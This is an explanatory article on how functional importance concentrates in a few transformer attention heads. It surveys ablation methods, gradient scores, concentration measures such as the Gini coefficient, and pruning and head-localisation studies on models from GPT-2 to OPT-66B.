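# Concentration of functional importance in a few attention heads and its implications for robustness

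## What attention heads do and how their importance is measured

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, that carry information from one place in a text to another. A model has hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers can measure a head's importance by disabling it in a trained model and recording what the model then gets wrong. Most heads usually make little difference when removed individually, but losing a handful can destroy an ability such as arithmetic. Concentration is the degree to which a small share of the heads accounts for most of the measured importance. It matters for robustness because a function that relies on a few heads may fail when those heads fail. Whether it does depends on how well the rest of the network can compensate, and removing heads one at a time is a poor way to judge this.

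Most of the experiments use open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, so claims about larger systems are extrapolations.

### From tokens to heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vector at each position to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

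Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a residual stream, the running sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block, which is made of neurons. Heads and MLP blocks both read from the stream and add their results to it, and whatever one component adds stays there unless another cancels it. The MLP block processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

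A head does this with four matrices that it acquires in training. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. To produce its output at position $i$, the head compares a query vector, $W_Q x_i$, with a key vector, $W_K x_j$, for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison is a dot product, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, divide by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. The softmax function then turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

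$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Finally the head takes a weighted average of value vectors, $W_V x_j$, and converts it back to the size of the residual stream with an output matrix:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

A transformer layer is usually described as concatenating the results of its attention heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. A layer's attention output is therefore a sum over heads, and an experimenter can delete one term without changing the others in that layer. The effects on the model's final output need not be additive, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum.

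Induction heads are a well-studied example of what a head can do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output raises that token's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head raises the logit of "sat". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the position after it.

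The small model Pythia-160m has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,920 in Qwen-2.5-14B. Both of these larger models use grouped-query attention, in which the heads in a group share keys and values and differ only in their queries. Heads in the same group are therefore less separate than they appear in the formula, and Bair and colleagues sometimes found several of the heads that matter for a task in one group.

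### Importance as the cost of removal

To ablate a head is to disable it by replacing its output with something else. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask $\xi_h$ in front of each head's term in the sum, so that the layer's attention output becomes $\sum_h \xi_h\, h(x)_i$. With every mask at one the model runs as normal, and setting a single mask to zero removes that head. The importance of head $h$ for a task $T$ is then performance before ablation minus performance after it. With accuracy as the measure, Bair and colleagues write this as

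$$\Delta_h T = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $M \setminus \{h\}$ the model without the head. A positive number means that the removal did harm. Negative numbers also occur: Michel and colleagues found heads whose removal improved the score.

A head's importance in this sense always depends on the task and the method used to measure it. Accuracy falls only when answers flip from right to wrong, while a difference in logits can also show that a correct answer has become less secure. Importance also measures necessity, not sufficiency, so a head can be indispensable to arithmetic but unable to do any without hundreds of others.

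Removing a head also changes the input to every later component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) therefore separates the total effect of an ablation, which includes downstream consequences, from the direct effect, which is measured with the other components held at their original values. Importance as defined above is a total effect, so it is smaller when later components partly compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

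A head is called task-specific if removing it badly harms one ability but leaves unrelated abilities largely intact, and universal if removing it harms many unrelated abilities at once. Bair and colleagues use both terms without a numerical threshold. They check for harm to other abilities on four general benchmarks of common sense, reading and knowledge, so a head that appears task-specific in their tests could still matter for a skill those benchmarks don't cover.

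### What to put in the head's place

Researchers commonly replace a head's output in one of three ways. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the output that the head produced on a different input. *The Hydra Effect* notes that mean ablation averages the activations before running the model, while resample ablation runs the model many times with different substitutes and averages the effects.

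Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. That output consists of a constant part, present on every input, and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing the head removes both, but later layers have adapted to the constant part, so the resulting residual stream can be unlike anything they met in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing a head that is irrelevant to a task may therefore push relevant components in higher layers off their usual inputs, making the irrelevant head look important.

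Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output, which is gentler but can hide the head's importance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt in the reference set is an English sentence about two people, a head whose output indicates that the text is English keeps that output and scores near zero. The average may also be a vector that no actual input produces.

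Resample ablation avoids that last problem because every replacement is an output the head actually produced, but it introduces another because the replacement carries information about the wrong input. The choice of that input determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark. If the replacements come from the Colosseum prompt in Italian, the experiment instead locates components that track the language, and the model may still recall the fact.

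Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that these methods mix together. Deletion is the loss of the information the head provided about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never arose in training. Only deletion is evidence of what the head does. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that harms task performance least, and they prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the current input can do better.

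Li and Janson then compared the methods on GPT-2-small using indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component (attention heads and MLP blocks together), the damage under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods was therefore spoofing. This inflation matters for concentration because it varies between heads, so it can change their ranking and their shares of the total importance. Li and Janson also ranked the components by a more careful method that swaps in activations from a matched prompt with different names. Zero ablation agreed with that ranking only moderately, with a rank correlation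 of 0.590, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for their own method.

However, zeroing does not always do more damage than replacement with the mean. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly less. A claim that a model depends on five heads is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which replacement was used. Specialists have not settled on a standard method. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same one.

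### The gradient shortcut

Testing heads one by one is slow. A single sweep over Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 evaluations of the model, and a greedy search that removes the worst head, sweeps again and repeats until it has five takes 5,120. Michel and colleagues proposed a cheaper score, the expected absolute derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error on an example) with respect to the head's mask:

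$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial h(x)}\right|$$

The second form follows from the chain rule, because the mask multiplies the head's output. The method saves computation because one forward pass and one backward pass per example give the derivatives for every mask, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of heads. The absolute value is inside the expectation because the effects of a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others would otherwise cancel out.

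The score measures how the loss responds when a head's mask is lowered slightly from one, whereas ablation sets the mask to zero. The two would agree if the loss changed linearly between those values. Li and Janson object that a gradient is local and can misstate a component's overall importance in a strongly nonlinear model. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a head helps or harms, which matters when measuring concentration. Michel and colleagues rescale the scores within each layer, which removes differences in overall size between layers, so a concentration figure computed from rescaled scores is not comparable with one computed from raw ablations. The score was originally used to choose which heads to prune, and pruning by $I_h$ gave better results than pruning by the performance drop measured when each head was removed alone.

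### Reading concentration from the scores

The simplest way to see concentration is to plot the heads in order of importance. A steep drop followed by a long flat tail means that a few heads account for most of the total importance. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores how much each head contributes to retrieving an answer from the prompt. It reports this shape in all six of its models, with a few large positive scores and the vast majority near zero.

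A cumulative curve tests the same ranking more directly. The experimenter removes the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and plots performance against the number removed. Any model degrades if it loses enough heads, so the curve needs a reference. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses five random orderings of all the heads. These match the number of heads removed but not the layers they come from, so a ranking that puts heads from a vulnerable layer near the top could produce a steeper drop for that reason alone.

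A top-$k$ share puts a number on the ranked plot: the summed importance of the $k$ highest heads divided by the sum over all heads. It depends on the choice of $k$. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, avoids that choice. With $N$ importance values sorted from smallest to largest, $x_1 \le \dots \le x_N$, the form that *MAGIC* (2026) applies to attention weights is

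$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\,x_i}{N\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i} - \frac{N+1}{N}$$

The Gini coefficient equals zero when all values are the same and $(N-1)/N$ when one head has all the importance. Both summaries assume that no value is negative, so an analyst must first decide how to treat heads whose removal improves performance. Data preparation can change the result considerably, so coefficients from different papers are not on a common scale. *RaPA* (2025), for example, computes Gini coefficients for the importance of individual network parameters, but first scales the values exponentially to magnify their differences.

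### A worked example

Consider a model that scores 10 on some task and has three heads of interest.

| Heads removed | Score | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 |

Single removals assign all the importance to A. Its top-1 share is 100%, and the Gini coefficient of the values 0, 0 and 6 is 0.67, the highest possible for three heads. The last row contradicts that picture: B and C together carry half of the score, and either can do the work without the other. The difference between the joint cost and the sum of the separate costs is the interaction term:

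$$I(B,C) = \Delta(B,C) - \Delta(B) - \Delta(C) = 5 - 0 - 0 = 5$$

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) applies the same formula to pairs, using the model's logits, and extends it to larger sets. A positive term like this one marks redundant heads, which can replace one another, so removing one has little effect but removing all of them has a large effect. If the effect of removing the pair is split evenly between its two heads, the values become 2.5, 2.5 and 6. A's share falls to 55% and the Gini coefficient to 0.21, although the model has not changed.

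The term can also be negative. Suppose two heads work in series, as an induction head and its partner in an earlier layer do, and removing either one lowers the score by 5. Removing both also lowers it by only 5, because the first removal already broke the chain. The interaction is therefore −5, and adding up the single removals counts the same loss twice. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports this kind of overlap in four models. Removing the five strongest induction heads and removing the rest of a larger group associated with induction had separate effects that summed to well over the effect of removing the whole group. Heimersheim and Nanda compare heads that can replace each other to an OR gate, which still works when one input is broken, and heads in series to an AND gate, which does not. The table also hints at overlap. Removing A lowers the score by 6 and removing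 the pair lowers it by 5, but removing A, B and C together can lower it by at most 10 if the score cannot fall below zero.

The gradient score also misses the importance of B and C. With A in place, the simplest smooth function that fits the table is $10 - 5(1-\xi_B)(1-\xi_C)$. Its derivative with respect to $\xi_B$ is $5(1-\xi_C)$, which is zero as long as C is present. A backup head is one that matters little in the intact model and much more once another head is removed. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless head to any score that uses only the head's activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone. They propose removing a chosen set of heads first and then measuring how much the effect of removing each remaining head grows. With B removed, the effect of removing C rises from 0 to 5, while the effect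 of removing a useless head would stay at 0. These measurements do not show whether C was supplying the same information all along or began to do so only after B was removed.

Testing every pair would expose such cases, but 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 1,024 heads make more than half a million. Bair and colleagues instead remove random subsets of heads, often in as few as 100 or 200 runs, and fit a linear model that treats interactions between heads as noise. Random subsets sometimes include both B and C. But if every run removed each head independently with a probability of one in ten, an ordinary linear fit would estimate an effect of about 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C, although the true effect of removing both is 5.

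### Three senses of robustness

Robustness has three meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is often quoted in support of another.

Ablation directly tests robustness to the loss of components by removing part of the model while keeping the inputs the same. Such loss rarely happens in ordinary use, and *The Hydra Effect* remarks that it is odd for a language model to withstand a kind of damage that will never occur when people run it.

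Robustness to changed or hostile inputs is how well an intact model handles misspelled, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading text. A model that depends on a single head for some ability could still handle all such inputs if that head does, while a model that spreads the ability over fifty heads could fail if they are all vulnerable to the same misleading input. Some experiments both change the input and disrupt heads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) corrupts the input and, in the same run, makes a randomly chosen half or more of the heads in one layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding text, to test whether recovery from the corruption depends on particular heads.

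The remaining sense is the stability of the internal structure across retraining. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether models with the same architecture and training data, but different random starting values, end up with the same heads. The evidence is mixed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that heads which focus on the preceding token emerge around the thousandth training step across runs, but in varying positions. Concentration can vary too. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), ten training runs of Pythia-160m all reached 91 to 99% accuracy on indirect object identification. One head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and in the last run the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five.

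### Three views of the important heads

Researchers interpret these uneven rankings differently. Some see the important heads as useful modules, in which training has gathered a particular ability where people can find, study and edit it. Others see them as weak points, where a small fault or a targeted attack could stop the model from doing something it otherwise does well. Sceptics argue that much of the concentration comes from removing heads one at a time, and that heads like B and C, which score zero when removed alone, hold a good part of the importance attributed to A.

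## How unevenly importance is spread across heads

All three views start from the observation that researchers can delete a large share of a trained model's heads with very little loss in performance. The headline figures range from 12% to 92% of heads. They come from different procedures applied to different kinds of model, and comparing the procedures resolves much of the disagreement.

### The 2019 pruning experiments

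Two groups independently observed this unevenness in 2019, while working on machine translation. Translation models of that period had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one token at a time. They therefore had three types of attention: encoder self-attention within the source sentence, decoder self-attention within the translation so far, and encoder-decoder attention, through which the decoder drew on the source. Both groups measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one.

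Michel and colleagues used an English-to-French translation model with six layers and 16 heads per layer for each type of attention, or 288 heads in all. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU. They zeroed each of the 96 encoder self-attention heads in turn. Only eight of these removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of the eight raised it. The most damaging removal lowered the score by 0.53 BLEU.

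They then tested each layer separately by keeping its best head and zeroing the other 15. In most layers this had little effect on the score, but in the last encoder-decoder layer the score fell by 13.56 points. They repeated the test on BERT, a 144-head model that reads text without generating any, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Reducing any single layer to one head lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

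Each of those tests left the rest of the network intact, so they do not show that a whole model could run on one head per layer. To find out how many heads a model could lose at once, Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads by the gradient importance score and removed them 10% at a time, lowest scores first, without retraining. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% with no noticeable damage. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. For BERT fine-tuned on three other language tasks, the limit was 50% or 60%.

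Any one of 92 of the 96 encoder heads could be removed without significant harm, but only about a fifth of the heads in the whole model could be removed together. Redundancy like that between heads B and C in the worked example would produce this gap, but so would many small losses adding up. The type of attention also explains part of the gap. When each type was pruned separately, removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads was catastrophic, whereas the model still produced translations scoring around 30 after losing 80% of the heads in either kind of self-attention.

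The unevenness develops during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-to-English model after successive passes through its training data. When they pruned it after the first or second pass, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onward, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original score.

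Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used a different procedure, in which the model continues to train while it loses heads. Their main model translated English into Russian and had 48 heads of each type. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and added a penalty for every gate that stayed open. A simple count of open gates cannot be optimised by gradient descent, because it jumps from one whole number to the next. They therefore made each gate a random variable that can take the values 0 and 1 exactly, and penalised the expected number of gates that are not zero:

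$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0)\bigr)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The group started training from the already trained model, and in the first experiments they froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of pruned encoder heads. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the group could delete the heads whose gates had closed.

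Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 on WMT, a standard translation dataset. On film and television subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25. The last heads removed mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

Voita and colleagues then put gates on all three types of attention and trained the whole model.

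| Dataset | Encoder self-attention heads left | Decoder self-attention heads left | Encoder-decoder heads left | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 |
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 |
| WMT | 12 | 21 | 25 | 29.36 |
| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 |
| Subtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | 32.4 |
| Subtitles | 27 | 31 | 46 | 32.24 |
| Subtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 32.23 |
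| Subtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 32.27 |

On subtitle translation, a model with 28 of its original 144 heads scored only 0.13 below the full model. Pruning removed encoder self-attention heads first and generally kept encoder-decoder heads longest, which agrees with Michel and colleagues. Encoder-decoder heads presumably lasted longest because the decoder needs them to access the source sentence.

Michel and colleagues removed 20% of all heads to test how many a trained network can lose when its remaining weights stay fixed. Voita and colleagues removed 79% of encoder heads to test how few are enough when the remaining weights can adjust. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. As Voita and colleagues reduced the number of heads, some of the remaining heads began to perform functions that other heads had performed before. The 79% figure is therefore weak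 evidence about how much the original model relied on the heads it lost.

The spare heads may also have been useful during training. When Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same small sets of heads, they performed worse than the pruned models. The smallest WMT configuration reached 28.41 BLEU from scratch, compared with 28.90 after pruning. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few.

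### A model with 4,608 heads

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in OPT-66B, a general-purpose language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads (72 in each of 64 layers). It is much larger than most of the models in this literature. Testing every head separately on their 14 tasks, which covered question answering, reading and common-sense reasoning, would have taken too much computation. Instead, they ranked the heads with the gradient score and removed the lowest 10% at a time, without retraining.

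Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were removed. Removing MLP blocks reduced accuracy sooner, after about 20% of them on prompts without worked examples and about 10% on prompts with them. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP blocks together lowered average accuracy by five percentage points on prompts without examples.

The remaining 30% is still nearly 1,400 heads, so the experiment shows that importance is uneven but not that it is concentrated in a handful of heads. The 70% figure also depends on ranking the heads separately for each task. When Bansal and colleagues swapped rankings between tasks, the choice of ranking made almost no difference up to 50% removal. At 70%, a ranking derived from a long reading-comprehension task caused a sharp drop in performance on two common-sense tasks. A single permanently pruned model could therefore probably lose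 fewer heads than the 70% figure suggests.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. On two of the tasks, it rose after 70% of the heads were removed, and on another the full model did poorly, so it had little accuracy to lose. Bansal and colleagues suggest that large language models may be undertrained. If that was true of OPT-66B, models trained for longer might make fuller use of their heads.

### Inactive heads and attention sinks

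The most systematic test on newer models measures only how many heads do almost nothing on a given input. Researchers usually suspect heads that put nearly all their attention on the first token of the text. A token that attracts this much attention despite meaning very little is called an attention sink.

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant to the head's job. The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. Models also tend to give the sink a value vector close to zero, so a head that puts nearly all its weight there outputs almost nothing and is effectively turned off.

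However, the attention pattern alone does not prove that a head is inactive. If 90% of the weight is on the sink, the other 10% may fall on tokens with large value vectors, and the output can still be substantial. A head can also appear active because it spreads its attention over several tokens, yet contribute almost nothing because their value vectors are all tiny. The sink is also not always the first token, since Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second and Llama-2-7B divides the weight between two.

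Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of detecting inactive heads. They started with six quantities:

- the average attention weight on the first token
- how widely each position spreads its attention
- the size of the first token's value vector
- the average size of all the value vectors
- the size of the head's output at the last token
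- the average size of its output over all tokens

The study used each quantity both unchanged and divided by the average for heads in the same layer, which gave twelve scores. A threshold on the score then marks some heads as inactive. To test this classification, the study zeroed the marked heads while the model answered MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The method selects heads separately for each input, so a head zeroed on one question may be left unchanged on the next. The 14 models came from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

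On average, 12.18% of the heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The score based on attention to the first token identified only 4.61% as removable. The most reliable indicator was the average size of a head's output relative to its layer, which ranked first in eight of the 14 models. The difference between first-token attention and the best alternative was largest in the OLMo family. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the first-token score identified 1.46% of heads as removable, and the best alternative identified 19.54%. Across all the models, the share found by the alternative scores ranged from 5.76% to 20.60%. This share also varied by benchmark, averaging 21.38% on questions about everyday physics and 14.45% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

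The 12% average is slightly optimistic because, for each model, it uses whichever of eleven scores did best on the same benchmark used to measure the result. It also comes from multiple-choice questions, which the model answers in a single pass. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that in longer generated text, silencing one head by mistake could ruin the rest of the output.

The figure is 12% here and 70% in OPT-66B, probably mainly because being inactive and being unimportant are different properties. A head can write a large vector into the residual stream that does not matter for the question at hand. Bansal and colleagues removed heads that a task did not need, whatever the size of their output, and accepted a somewhat larger loss. Newer models may also use more of their heads, but no experiment has separated these explanations.

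### When no single head matters much

In some measurements, hardly any heads are important. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), which is mainly about protecting user text that an attacker could recover from a model's internal states, reports the effects of 60 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. It measures each effect by KL divergence, in nats, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. On ordinary text, the largest effect of any head measured was 0.005 nats, while the MLP block in the same layer had an effect roughly 24 times as large.

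The strongest head has about as much effect per weight as the MLP block, because an MLP block in GPT-2 small also contains about 24 times as many weights as one attention head. None of the 60 heads appears to be essential to the model, but they come from five of its twelve layers, and an important head could be in one of the other seven.

When GPT-2 small has to copy text, a few heads matter much more than most others. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave the model four random words followed by the first three again, and measured the log-probability of the correct fourth word. Huang zeroed each head on 100 examples, chose the five whose removal did the most damage, and tested them on another 100. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. For randomly chosen heads the average was 0.029, and none of 1,000 random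 draws of five heads matched the selected five. These figures can't be compared directly with Bell's, which measure changes across the whole vocabulary rather than the loss on one correct answer. But averaging over ordinary text could easily hide a head that matters a great deal in the few places where the model needs to copy.

Huang's results also show how much the choice of metric can matter. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems. Ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero, so every head would appear equally unimportant for arithmetic if measured by accuracy, even though log-probability can still fall when a head is removed.

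The point at which code zeroes a head's output can change how heads rank by importance. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of a layer's attention output after the output matrix had mixed the heads' contributions. The resulting importance scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

In the correct list, four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers and the other is in the last. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks heads in the same model by how closely their attention follows the induction pattern, and its top five are all in middle layers. So the heads whose attention looks most like copying are not the ones whose removal most damages copying. This may be because Huang used zero ablation, which can give later layers inputs unlike those in training, and an early head has more layers after it to disrupt.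 The model may also have other ways to copy. When *The Communication Map of a Transformer* mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of its four models, the models lost only part of the benefit from repeated text, between 3.6% and 63.7%. The two larger models lost the least, with 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a text classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a language model's behaviour. They scored each head's influence by multiplying three quantities: how strongly the head's output pushes towards one verdict, the head's share of its layer's attention output, and the layer's share of the total. A few heads in the last two layers dominated the scores. Influence was similarly concentrated when the classifier made errors, with one head in the final layer pushing strongly towards a false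 alarm.

Yet when Bouger and colleagues removed six dominant heads at once, the classifier's performance barely changed. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from about 0.91 by between 0.007 and 0.015, depending on how they chose the heads. They suspect that the network is redundant and larger than the task requires, but they did not test this. They also report no comparison with removing six random heads, so it is hard to say whether this small loss was unusual. The experiment does show that a head can supply much of the signal behind a decision without being necessary for it.

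Given these results, it is misleading to call a model concentrated without naming the task and the measure. GPT-2 small has heads that stand out on copying, but none of the heads Bell tested stand out on ordinary text. Importance in the injection classifier is concentrated when measured by each head's contribution, but much less so when measured by how far performance drops when heads are removed.

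### Why a prunable head may still be useful

Attention heads that researchers can delete may still have a function. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which zeroing a head could leave the model's predictions unharmed on Wikipedia articles but damage them on computer code from GitHub. Such a head would appear removable on a benchmark of encyclopedia questions, as would a redundant head.

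Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, asks a different question: could an idle head do something if it got a second chance? The experiments use BLOOM, a family of language models in which 31 to 44% of heads place most of their attention on the first token. Schallon attributes this to ALiBi, BLOOM's method of representing word order, which lowers a head's attention to a token in proportion to its distance. The size of the penalty differs between heads. In a layer with $H$ heads, numbered from zero, head $h$ gets the slope

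$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

The heads stuck on the first token are mostly high-numbered. ALiBi's formula gives these heads the mildest penalties, though Schallon argues that they face the steepest. With 16 heads, the slope falls from about 0.71 for the first head to 0.0039 for the last. Perhaps only the high-numbered heads can reach back to the first token from far away, which would explain where the sinks appear without making ALiBi their cause.

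The repair does not depend on the explanation being correct. In BLOOM-1b7, Schallon replaced the query, key and value weights of the stuck heads with random ones and set their output weights to zero so that the heads would not disturb the model at first. Schallon then froze almost everything else and resumed training. The number of heads with normal attention patterns rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the stuck heads without first resetting them restored none of them.

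The evidence that the revived heads improved the model is mixed. Schallon measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. Perplexity fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on a separate set of varied prompts. A version retrained on general web text improved on other web text, from 32.42 to 29.30, but also got worse on the varied prompts. Training perplexity fell even further when Schallon reset 14 heads that had been working normally, so at least some of the gain probably came from the extra training rather than from reviving idle heads. The experiment shows that a head stuck on the first token can learn to attend elsewhere, but not that leaving it idle made the original model worse.

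## The case that important heads are useful modules

Researchers who see the important heads as useful modules think concentration means that heads divide up the model's work, much as a programmer puts each calculation into its own function. When a handful of heads do an essential part of the work behind an ability, people can use them to turn that ability up, down or off. An ability spread thinly over a thousand heads would be hard to study or change without affecting the model's other abilities.

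A steep importance ranking does not show that the top heads are useful modules, because a head that is essential to arithmetic could also be essential to everything else, or it could matter only for the wording of one test. Bair and colleagues ran the broadest search for heads that affect one ability but not others, regardless of how the test is worded. They studied six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

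### Finding the heads in a hundred runs

Bair and colleagues avoid the cost of a greedy search by removing random subsets of heads, in five steps:

1. Choose a test of the ability and take a small sample from it. For mathematics they used 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.
2. Draw up a list of runs, each with a different random subset of heads to zero. Balance the subsets so that every head is missing from about the same number of runs.
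3. Evaluate the model once for each subset and record its accuracy.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the accuracy from the missing heads, with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero.
5. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients, remove them all, and test the model on the full datasets.

With $m$ runs and $N$ heads, the subsets form a table $\Phi$ of ones and zeros, where $\Phi_{ij}=1$ means that run $i$ leaves out head $j$. The recorded accuracies form a list $y$. The regression, known as Lasso, looks for the effects $x$ that minimise

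$$\frac{1}{2m}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, which the regression also estimates. The first term measures how badly the predicted accuracies fit the recorded ones. The second sums the absolute values of the effects, so a head gets a non-zero effect only if this lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 100 runs left out 2% of the heads, or about 20, so each head was missing from about two runs.

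### Why so few runs can be enough

One hundred accuracies cannot normally determine 1,024 unknown effects, because infinitely many combinations of effects would fit them. The method therefore relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a small number $k$ of the heads substantially affect the task. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, uses this kind of assumption to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements.

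Identifying the five important heads among 1,024 takes about 43 well-chosen yes-or-no measurements, because there are about 9.3 trillion possible sets of five and each answer can at best halve the number remaining. For $k$ important heads among $N$, the number of measurements grows like $k \log(N/k)$. Doubling the number of heads in the model therefore adds only about five measurements, whereas it doubles the number needed to test every head individually.

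Compressed sensing theory shows that random measurements can come within a constant factor of this figure, even though they are chosen without knowing the answer. Random subsets work because two different short lists of heads will usually predict clearly different accuracies. However, the guarantee applies to linear systems, and language models are not linear. Bair and colleagues use the theory only as informal motivation.

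They therefore assume additivity, meaning that the damage from removing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The redundant heads B and C in the worked example break this assumption, and the search would probably miss them. If each run leaves out 2% of the heads, the chance that at least one of 100 runs leaves out both members of a given pair is only about 4%. Removing small subsets makes the linear approximation more accurate, but it also makes redundancy harder to detect.

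*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, a 2024 paper, provides some independent support for sparsity. It reports how accuracy on two-digit arithmetic changed when each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads was zeroed in turn. Accuracy fell by 2% or less for 976 heads and by 10% or more for only three. The largest drop was from 74.8% to 53.4%.

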